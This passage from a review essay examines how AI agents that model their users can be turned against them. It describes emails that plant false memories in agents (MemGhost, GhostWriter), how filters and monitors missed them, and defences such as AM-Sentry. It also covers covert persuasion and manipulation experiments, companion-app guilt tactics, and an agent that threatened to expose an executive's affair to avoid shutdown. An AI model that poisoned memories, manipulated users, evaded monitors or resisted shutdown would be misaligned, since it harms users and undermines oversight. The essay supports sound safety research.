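A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. With the persuading chatbot, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but those who did were right about the books 80.1% of the time. So the main difficulty was suspecting the chatbot at all. The low score in the group with labels is harder to interpret, because participants who saw a "Sponsored" label may not have thought of it as bias.

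It isn't clear that the persuasion left people worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, a chatbot that hides its intent may do process harm with little outcome harm in this case, while an agent that promotes flights at twice the price would do both.

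Salvi and colleagues did not compare a chatbot that adapted to the reader with one that gave everyone the same pitch, so the effect of a user model remains unknown. Advertisers would have an obvious use for a user model. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that slipped in undisclosed ads, or one that labelled its ads. The advertised products depended on the conversation, and the article notes that a full chat history would give a much richer profile. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), the paper about this experiment, reports that adding ads lowered the model's scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. A general test of quality would therefore probably miss the ads.

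Advertisers can also direct ads at the agent instead of the user. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver ads through the tools an agent uses. The user may see only the resulting recommendation.

### False memories planted by strangers

A sponsor needs the cooperation of the company that runs the agent, but an attacker doesn't. Anyone who knows a user's address can send her an email, and an agent that manages her inbox will read it. The agent may mistake something in the email for a fact worth remembering and save it, which poisons the memory store.

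Suppose the false note is that the user trusts a particular investment firm. Months later, she asks where to put her savings, and the agent recommends that firm because she seems to prefer it. The recommendation looks like ordinary personalisation. The attacker did not have to persuade her of anything or even know much about her.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested such attacks on two agents, using a program named MemGhost to write the emails. One agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running on GPT-5.4. The other was an assistant the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents checked the mail on a schedule in background mode and at the user's request in foreground mode. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent saved the false memory, its reply to the user revealed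 nothing, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session. The table shows the rate of full success in 56 test cases.

| Agent | Background | Foreground | Foreground, and the user asks what it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK agent | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Asking the agent to report its actions usually exposed the attack, but often didn't prevent it. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected its later behaviour in 48.2%. The user would have to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the memory. In background mode, the agent may not send her any message.

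MiniMax-M2.5, one of the other models, saved nearly all the false memories in foreground mode, but it revealed most of them because it printed its intermediate steps in its replies. Zhang and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder for users to notice as agents learn to leave these steps out.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studied a similar attack, GhostWriter, on five memory systems. Each system first processed the emails, meetings and calendar entries of a simulated working week. The researchers then sent a malicious email or calendar invitation and later gave the agent an ordinary task. The agents saved the malicious content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. In one scenario, a false note about a colleague's new address led the agent to send the user's mail to the attacker.

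Activation rates varied with the design of the memory. ExpeL, a system that treats memories as examples of past work rather than as established facts, had the lowest rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. But when a conventional attack gave the agent direct orders, ExpeL followed them 92% of the time.

### How realistic the attacks are

Both studies used invented users and simulated or isolated mailboxes. The Hacker News, a security news site, notes that the MemGhost tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not show whether it would get past a spam filter. Zhang later told the site that his team had sent the emails through ordinary Gmail accounts. Some ended up in spam, but in more than half of cases the agent still saved the false memory without telling the user. This result is not in the original paper and does not cover the attack's later effect on the agent.

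The developers of OpenClaw raised two other objections. Zhang and colleagues did not test the arrangement that OpenClaw's security guidance recommends, in which a separate agent with no memory and no access to files reads untrusted mail and passes on a summary. They also left out the more expensive Claude Opus models. In a public challenge, thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, but The Hacker News points out that the challenge was about stealing information, not planting it.

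The GhostWriter figures have similar limits. Torres and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive models, which may be easier to fool, and adapted the memory systems to work as office assistants. They also chose the later task to match the planted memory. In real use, a false note might stay in memory for months before a relevant question came up, or it might never matter.

The percentages therefore measure how often an attack works once several conditions hold, not how likely a user is to suffer one. Neither study reports an attack on a real person, but researchers have planted memories in commercial products. In 2024, according to The Hacker News, Johann Rehberger used web content to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which made it leak a user's data in later conversations. OpenAI blocked the route the data took, but outside content could still get into the memory.

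### Recording sources, asking the user and screening

Existing defences against malicious instructions did poorly against MemGhost. A filter for incoming mail missed 91.6% of its messages. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still saved the false memory 49.1% of the time. A monitor that reviewed the agent's actions missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the Claude Code SDK agent. Zhang and colleagues recommend controls on the memory store itself, though they did not test them. The agent would record where each note came from, ask the user before saving anything sensitive, and log every change.

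Torres and colleagues tested a defence, AM-Sentry, that takes the source into account. In one version, a language model scores each note before the agent saves it. The score *o* for its origin is 1 if the user said it, 0.2 if it came from an untrusted email, and 0 if the source is unknown. The score *t* for its type is 1 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0 for a fact. The note's vulnerability is then

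V = t × (1 − o)

and AM-Sentry rejects the note if V is 0.6 or more. An instruction from an untrusted email scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so it fails. But a preference can never score more than 0.5, whatever its source. This rule would therefore let a stranger's claim about which investment firm the user trusts into her memory. A second rule rejects notes that seem unreliable or useless, but it would accept this one if the model judged it essential for future tasks. This version of AM-Sentry still admitted most of the malicious notes.

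The strictest version scores each note on seven criteria, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories, and whether anyone can verify it. A second model then looks for signs that the note has fooled the first. With three of the four models, this reduced the share of malicious notes the agent saved to 15% on average. With the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, the agent still saved 77%, so the defence depends on a capable judge.

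AM-Sentry can also screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. With both checks, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on three models and about 20% on Llama. The agents did nearly as well as before on questions and tasks about the simulated week. But the attackers in this test did not know about the defence and sent only one message. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a screen that rejects one message will probably reject similar ones.

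Asking the user to confirm notes would help most with false notes about the user herself, because she knows better than any judge whether she trusts an investment firm. It would help less with a note about her bank's transfer limit, which she might have to look up. The number of requests might be manageable for a chatbot, since the 65 people with saved memories in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 32 entries each. An agent that reads mail every day would probably save far more entries, and a user who receives many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

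None of these controls would reliably protect the user from the company that runs the agent, because the company also runs the memory store and writes the agent's instructions. A record of sources could show her that a note came from a stranger's email, but it wouldn't show that the company had used the system prompt to make the agent favour an airline.

### Stealing a user model and altering it

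An attacker who steals a user model learns what it contains, such as the user's debts, illnesses or fear of failure. He can use this to write a convincing scam or, like the seller in the game by Alon and colleagues, to charge her as much as she is willing to pay. But he has to approach her himself, and the theft doesn't change her agent's advice. The agent might warn her about him.

An attacker who alters the user model may learn nothing about the user, but he influences her through an agent she already trusts. The agent works against her while following what it takes to be her wishes. Memory poisoning also differs from the danger described in the five premises, because it makes the user model inaccurate, whereas Premise 1 requires an accurate one. Better user modelling would make the problem worse only if it led the agent to rely more on its notes.

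Some attacks exploit both an agent's memory and its ability to act for the user. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a planted memory later causes an agent to add the attacker's account to a calendar event, which reveals the user's personal information.

Theft and tampering also need different remedies. Storing less about the user limits what a thief can take, but an attacker can still add a false note to an almost empty memory store. Recording where each note came from makes false ones easier to find but doesn't stop anyone from copying the true ones. A user who discovers an altered memory can correct it and reconsider the decisions that depended on it, but deleting the agent's notes after a theft doesn't remove the thief's copy.

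## How far people's decisions shift

According to premise 5, an agent's influence shifts people's decisions, and shifts them more than it would if the agent had no model of them. Many experiments have measured how much AI systems influence people. Far fewer have measured how much of that influence comes from knowing the person, by comparing an AI system that has information about someone with the same system without it.

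### AI systems against expert persuaders

One way to judge an AI system's influence is to compare it with skilled people doing the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

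In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings than the control conversation did.

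| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| People recruited online at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The coaching showed them what the AI system would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

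The AI systems' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also reduced checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more.

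The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so claims didn't have to be true to persuade. Participants were also hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. A user therefore can't count on noticing when an agent misinforms her.

Persuasion also affected how much people donated. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had spent years raising money for. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

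The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation has little lasting effect on most people's opinions, but a user who signs a contract on the day of the conversation may still be bound by it after she has forgotten the arguments.

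The persuaders in these experiments had no earlier contact with the participants, so the AI systems' large immediate effect did not depend on weeks of notes about each person.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In other experiments, the AI system had an aim that it concealed from the user. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss financial choices, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict, with AI agents. A neutral agent served the user's interests, a manipulative agent pursued a hidden objective, and a third did the same using established psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants shifted towards harmful options.

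| Agent | Financial choices | Emotional choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden objective raised the rate of shifts towards harmful options by 24 to 30 percentage points, and the psychological tactics did not raise it further. These figures are imprecise because the 233 participants were divided among three agents, but the difference from the neutral agent is large. Even with the neutral agent, more than a third of the financial choices shifted towards a harmful option.

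Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger set of nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and took place in the United States, Britain and India. In two conditions, the researchers gave the model a covert goal. In one of these, they also instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other they instructed it not to deceive the participant or invent information. The control group read information cards instead of talking to the model.

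The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what the conversation added to reading a biased selection of facts. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action in principle and then with money. The model changed what people believed and did, but the results differed between subjects and between countries. A company that tested its agent on British political questions would therefore not know how the agent influences health decisions in India.

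Because manipulative techniques are only weakly linked to success, a company that counted manipulative phrases in its agent's messages could badly misjudge the agent's influence. The weak link also fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that psychological tactics added nothing. Perhaps obvious pressure puts some people on their guard, or perhaps the number of claims matters more than the technique, as in the contest with the debaters.

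Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so their experiments measure small changes with low stakes. People might think harder when their savings are at risk, or they might be more anxious and easier to influence.

### What personal information adds

One experiment seemed to show that an AI system persuades people better when it has personal information about them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to choose arguments that were more likely to convince the participant.

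Participants who debated a GPT-4 given the six facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a person without the facts. With a GPT-4 that lacked the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, which was not a significant difference. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the facts.

The relevant comparison for premise 5 is between GPT-4 with and without personal information. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal information raised the odds by 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, p = 0.07), which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

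Suppose half of the people who debate the ordinary GPT-4 end up above a certain level of agreement. Raising the odds by 48.7% would bring that share to about 60%. But the interval for the share runs from about 49% to about 69%, so the information might have been very useful or made no difference.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of personal information more precisely. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They personalised the models in three ways:

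- They put the participant's initial opinion, and a written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further facts, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model on the same kinds of information to predict which of several possible replies would persuade the participant most, and had the chatbot send that one.

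On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. The confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.64, so the effect was probably real. But none of the three methods added more than one point in any of the experiments, and other changes to the models mattered more:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | +0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 |
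| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | +2.29 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness, in open models | +2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |

Two other studies also had conflicting results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages that matched the reader's psychological profile. In studies with 1,788 people in total, these messages were significantly more influential than unmatched messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that tailoring political messages to demographic details did not help in their own experiment. But they agree that this result isn't conclusive, because they tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and more powerful models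 might do better.

### Why the studies disagree

The correction removed some of the disagreement. The debate experiment no longer establishes that personal information helped GPT-4, and its result is compatible with a small effect like the one in the larger study. Each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people, which is too few to measure a small difference.

The length of the messages may explain some of the remaining difference. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered. In the larger study, conversations averaged seven turns, and one model made more than 25 checkable claims when instructed to use information. In their later study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making many claims may raise the chance that a person hears the one they are most receptive to.

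To see why this would make personal information less valuable, suppose each argument has a 10% chance of being one that convinces a particular user. A user model helps the agent choose, which doubles the chance to 20%. With *n* independent arguments, the probability that at least one convinces her is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With two arguments, the user model raises P from 19% to 36%. With 37 arguments, it raises P only from 98% to almost 100%, so an AI system that can make that many arguments gains little from predicting which one will work.

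An agent often has room to show its user only a few things, such as three flights, or one line about a rival's offer in her morning summary. If this explanation is right, knowing her would help the agent more in such cases than it helped the models in long political conversations, but nobody has tested this.

The studies also used different personal information. A psychological profile may be a better guide to what will convince someone than age and political affiliation, which are weak clues. An agent that reads its user's mail for weeks might learn that she hates set-up work, gives in near deadlines and trusts her sister's opinion. None of the conversation experiments supplied a record like this. But the second and third methods in the larger study used opinions, reasons and nine further facts, and they still added less than a point.

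An AI system without a profile still learns about the person during the conversation. If a participant says she opposes a tax because of her small business, it can address that. The experiments therefore measure the value of extra information at the start, not the whole value of modelling the user. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a fixed 200-word message, and found the conversations 2.9 points more persuasive with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Part of that gain may come from responding to the individual, but a conversation also contains more information than a short message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a user model.

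Most of this research is about politics, where the relevant facts are largely the same for everyone, while the facts relevant to a personal decision depend on the person.

Knowing the person makes persuasion only slightly more effective in short political conversations, but we don't know how much difference it makes when an agent advises its user about their own life.

### Wanting a companion more and enjoying it less

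AI models can also influence people through a relationship that builds up over time. In her talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) describes a month-long trial that the UK AI Security Institute ran with 3,500 people. The researchers changed the activations of language models to make them more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model encourages users to treat it as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. The researchers also varied how much time people spent with the models.

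Over the month, participants wanted the AI's company more even though they enjoyed it less. They became most attached to models that sought a relationship moderately, rather than to those that sought it most strongly. Emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but had no lasting benefit for their psychological or social well-being. Gausen adds that the conversations may have taken time from other activities that would have benefited people.

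The findings suggest that frequent use of a product doesn't show that it is good for people. A company that trained its agent to maximise daily use or immediate approval might end up with the moderately relationship-seeking behaviour that creates the strongest attachment.

Gausen also mentions games in which 16,000 people had a financial or other incentive to hide information from an AI partner. The AI systems were better than humans at getting people to reveal it. An agent with both abilities could become more attractive to its user while learning more about her, though separate experiments tested the two abilities.

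Some companion apps try to influence users' decisions about when to stop talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The chatbot responded to more than a third of them with a tactic to delay the user, such as making her feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

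People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to consider the app manipulative and to want to stop using it. A chatbot needs hardly any model of the user to use these tactics, since it only has to recognise a goodbye. With a better model, it might be able to predict which users will stay out of guilt and which will delete the app.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

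Experiments show what AI systems can do to people under conditions that researchers choose. To study ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, which also found high approval ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs about reality, her value judgements or her actions.

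Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life. The share of conversations with the potential to disempower users rose over the period studied. In some cases, Claude agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote complete messages to partners and relatives that users apparently sent word for word.

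A person who has ten conversations a day will have a thousand in about three months, so a risk that is low per conversation could be considerable for someone who consults an agent about everything. This doesn't mean everyone should expect one severe case in that time, because the risk is concentrated in certain subjects and probably in certain users.

The researchers could see the conversations but not what happened in the users' lives, so they measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. For example, a user who sends a message that Claude wrote may have wanted to say exactly that. The data also include no comparison group, so we can't tell what these users would have decided without Claude. The study shows that the worrying patterns occur in real use, but not how far they shift people's decisions.

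### An interface that exposes manipulation

If people are influenced because they don't notice an agent's tactics, pointing the tactics out might protect them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a test of this with 488 Americans, who asked an AI system for advice on a subject such as managing money. The system secretly tried to lead them towards a harmful belief, for example by encouraging high-risk decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

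About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative replies as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When a user opens a labelled reply, the interface highlights the manipulative phrase, explains how it may affect her, and states the hidden aim it may serve. A notice after the system's third reply introduced these features, and participants could then choose whether to look at the explanations.

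With the ordinary window, participants moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also thought the advice was more biased and trusted the system's intentions less. DISARM had a smaller but still significant effect on whether they planned to follow the advice.

The 15.3-point rise may overstate the effect of the manipulation. Participants discussed beliefs they had rated low beforehand, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same beliefs again, even if nobody has influenced them. This drift would affect both groups equally, so the 12-point difference between them would remain. If it accounted for 3 of the 15.3 points, DISARM would have removed nearly all of the system's influence.

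The warnings worked even though participants with DISARM questioned the system's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They more often challenged its arguments or asked for alternatives, and in 40.5% of messages they simply continued the conversation. Those who resisted little moved further towards the harmful belief, but this is only a correlation, and people who were harder to persuade may have argued more.

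Before each reply, the manipulative system wrote down which tactic and hidden aim it would use. DISARM took its labels from this plan, an advantage it would lack in practice. The researchers also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

Even access to an agent's plans might not be enough, since the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained rarely wrote down a harmful motive.

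The experiment also doesn't show which part of DISARM helped. A general warning that the system could be manipulative might have made participants just as cautious. Because everyone talked to a manipulative system, the experiment couldn't measure how often false warnings would lead people to reject honest advice. Explaining how a particular phrase works may be more effective than the warning and "Sponsored" labels that failed in the e-book experiment, but the two experiments differ too much to establish this.

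### Months with an agent that remembers and acts

No study has measured how people's decisions change over months of using an agent that remembers them and acts for them. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI measured attachment and well-being. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of students' conversations and used them to test how models' answers changed, but did not measure what the students decided. Most of the experiments on persuasion lasted less than an hour.

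A longer period could increase the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points and 4 of them remain a month later. If a second conversation adds another 10, the total is 14, of which 5.6 remain after another month. If *d* is the effect of each conversation and *r* the share that remains by the next one, the total just after a conversation approaches

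d / (1 − r) = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

More frequent conversations would leave less time for the effect to fade. But the calculation assumes that each conversation adds as much as the first, which is unlikely if the agent repeats its arguments. A user may also learn from bad advice and trust the agent less. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research. The available evidence comes mainly from simulations. In one, reported in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), language models playing users gave in more often after a longer exchange.

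An agent that acts for its user can also influence her decisions in a way that persuasion experiments don't measure. If it leaves an offer out of a summary, it may change what she decides without changing any of her opinions. Researchers wouldn't detect this by asking her to rate her beliefs before and after, so they would have to record what she bought, cancelled or never considered.

Researchers could test premise 5 directly by giving people an agent for several months, with its memory switched off for a randomly chosen half of them. The agent would have the same tools and aims in both groups, and the researchers would compare the groups' decisions. They would also have to ask people whether they regretted their decisions, since an agent with a memory may lead people to make better ones.

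Such a study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual threshold, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 60% of users without the memory stayed with their agent and 70% with it, about 350 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If the memory raised the share only to 62%, the study would need about 9,300 people in each group. A company with millions of users could easily run an experiment of that size, but it would be testing whether its own product manipulates people.

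## Risk taxonomies for such agents, and the rules that resemble them

A company that wants to test whether its agent manipulates people can start from a risk taxonomy, a list that sorts possible harms into categories, to decide what to look for. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk. Seven recent publications cover agents that model people, model themselves, or merely seem to have a mind. Some start with what the system can do, and others start with whoever exerts the influence or the person affected by it.

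### Risks that follow from an ability

Nguyen starts from theory of mind, as does Street (2024) in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*. Nguyen separates risks to users from risks that arise when language models interact with each other. Users face loss of privacy, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), deception, and unintended anthropomorphism (taking the system to be more human than it is). When models interact, one may exploit another, conflicts may escalate, and models may secretly collude.

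Street pairs each risk with a benefit of the same ability. An assistant that infers what a user means can handle a vague request for help with a tax return, but it might also treat a complaint about her boss as an instruction to send a resignation email. If it can tell what she already knows, it can explain at the right level, but it can also work out which facts to withhold. The pairing is useful because it shows what users would lose if a company removed the ability. Street's group-level categories are collective alignment, cooperation or competition, and moral judgement.

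Street also suggests why an agent that reveals its user model may seem to have a mind. A user who believes that the agent thinks she is sad is already treating it as something that thinks.

*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes self-models in its discussion of risk. It uses "awareness" to mean a working ability to represent something, not consciousness. It distinguishes metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness (knowing one's identity and limits), social awareness (which includes theory of mind) and situational awareness. It lists deception and manipulation, misplaced trust, and loss of human control as risks of these abilities.

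*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of risks from strategic reasoning, with seven categories and 20 subcategories. Such reasoning could let a model pursue objectives that conflict with its users' intentions. One category, influence operations, includes tailoring persuasion to a decision-maker's role, building trust to exploit it later, and controlling what people learn by selecting and framing information. An agent would be controlling information in this way if it left a rival's offer out of a morning summary to keep its user from switching.

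Kumarage and colleagues also tested 11 open reasoning models on more than 1,000 scenarios and detected risky behaviour at rates from 14% to 73%, depending on the model. Newer generations had much lower rates, but the researchers suspect that these models may have recognised that they were being tested. Each scenario was a single written prompt, so the tests could not show a model building up trust over weeks.

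### Risks sorted by who exerts the influence or whom it affects

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* reports on a workshop in March 2026 at which 30 experts discussed the risks of agents. It names four influence problems:

- People use their agents to manipulate other people.
- Agents steer the people they interact with.
- Attackers manipulate agents.
- Advertisers, developers and other businesses shape an agent's behaviour without attacking it.

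The paper argues that each problem needs different safeguards. A filter for malicious emails, for example, does nothing about an advertising contract.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people treat an AI system as if it had a human mind. It groups 21 concerns by what is mainly at stake: people's beliefs, their emotions, their control over their own decisions, moral questions such as who is responsible, or society and its institutions. Many of these concerns could arise even with a system that doesn't model anyone, such as a chatbot with a warm voice and no memory.

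Freire and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who thought ChatGPT had more knowledge and reasoning ability were more likely to accept its advice. People who thought it had more emotions and feelings were slightly less likely to accept it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an agent might sway a decision more by seeming competent than by claiming to have feelings, such as saying it would miss its user.

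In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose agents whose main purpose is to support a particular person over a long time. They sort these agents by what each one tries to change in the person. An agent that helps someone learn may weaken their skills, one that works on their habits may manipulate or shame them, and one that manages their commitments may take over too many of their decisions. They also warn that an agent could choose to influence people when they are lonely, tired or overloaded.

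The table compares the seven taxonomies. For *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, it covers only the four influence problems.

| Taxonomy | Capability | Source of pressure | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Theory of mind | Bad actors, developers, misaligned models | Lost privacy, deception, misplaced trust, conflict or collusion between models |
| Street | Theory of mind | Training on feedback, commercial incentives, bad actors | Misread goals, manipulation, sycophancy, unhealthy attachment |
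| Li and colleagues | Four kinds of awareness | The system's own goals, malicious users | Deception, misplaced trust, loss of control |
| Kumarage and colleagues | Strategic reasoning | The system's own objectives | Distorted decisions, weakened oversight |
| *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* | Acting for people with little oversight | Other people, the agent, attackers, businesses | Loss of free choice |
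| Freire and colleagues | Seeming to have a mind | Design choices, commercial and political interests | False beliefs, attachment, weaker control over one's decisions, blurred responsibility |
| Ding and colleagues | A long-term model of a person | Pursuit of engagement and revenue | Manipulation, dependency, lost privacy |

The taxonomies disagree most about the source of pressure, which is the subject of premise 4. Kumarage and colleagues look for it in the model, while Ding and colleagues look mainly at what the company rewards. Evidence from companion apps supports the second view. Freire and colleagues note that one app, Flourish, used none of the manipulative farewells that researchers found in others, and conclude that such tactics are a design choice. But an agent that blackmails someone to avoid being shut down has no commercial incentive, so a taxonomy needs to cover both sources.

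### Four cases

A taxonomy should have a place for harms that researchers have already produced in experiments. Four cases make a reasonable test: the chatbot that learned to encourage harmful habits only in gameable users, the models that adopted a user's mistake because it was in their notes, the email that planted a false memory, and the agent that threatened to reveal an executive's affair. In the table, "yes" means a category describes the main features of the case, and "partly" means it describes some of them.

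| Taxonomy | Targeting gameable users | Agreement driven by memory | Planted memory | Leverage against an executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Street | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kumarage and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Freire and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | No |
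| Ding and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

The planted memory is the hardest case to classify. A taxonomy that starts from theory of mind or strategic reasoning covers harm from a system that understands people too well, but this attack works by giving the agent a false picture of its user. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* covers it, since one of the paper's four problems is the manipulation of agents by outsiders. It also says that an attacker who alters an agent's memory can "effectively gaslight humans". Ding and colleagues list persistent false memories among the failures to test for, but they discuss memory mostly in terms of privacy.

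Although Street's categories leave out the planted memory, she does describe its effect when she warns that an agent with a wrong idea of what its user wants may take serious actions on the user's behalf. But she attributes such errors to the ambiguity of language, so a company that followed her analysis would try to infer users' wishes better instead of checking where a memory came from.

Sycophancy raises a similar problem. Street reasons that a model able to predict its effect on users' feelings can more easily say what pleases them. That may explain some sycophancy, but much of the agreement that Bensal and colleagues measured came from incomplete notes, not from insight into the user's feelings. Street's category fits the harm, but making a model worse at theory of mind would probably not remove it. Kumarage and colleagues' category of reward hacking, the exploitation of badly specified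 objectives, could include flattery that earns approval, but it doesn't fit notes that are merely incomplete.

The blackmail doesn't fit Nguyen's category of deception, since the agent's threat was open and the affair was real. It doesn't fit Freire and colleagues' account well either, because the executive could fear what the agent might send without having any illusions about its mind. Ding and colleagues concentrate on harm to the person the agent supports, and they don't consider an agent that threatens someone to stay in operation. Kumarage and colleagues' subcategory on manipulating leaders is closer, but it describes tailored persuasion rather than threats. Another of their subcategories covers models that resist replacement. One of its warning signs is output "designed to make successor models appear inferior", which resembles an agent disparaging a rival assistant.

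### The user model and the self-model in one scheme

Li and colleagues come closest to treating user models and self-models together. They put self-awareness and theory of mind in one framework and warn that a system with some of both could deceive or manipulate more effectively. But they sort the risks by outcome, with theory of mind discussed mainly under manipulation, and self-preservation under loss of control. They don't say which harms require both self-awareness and theory of mind.

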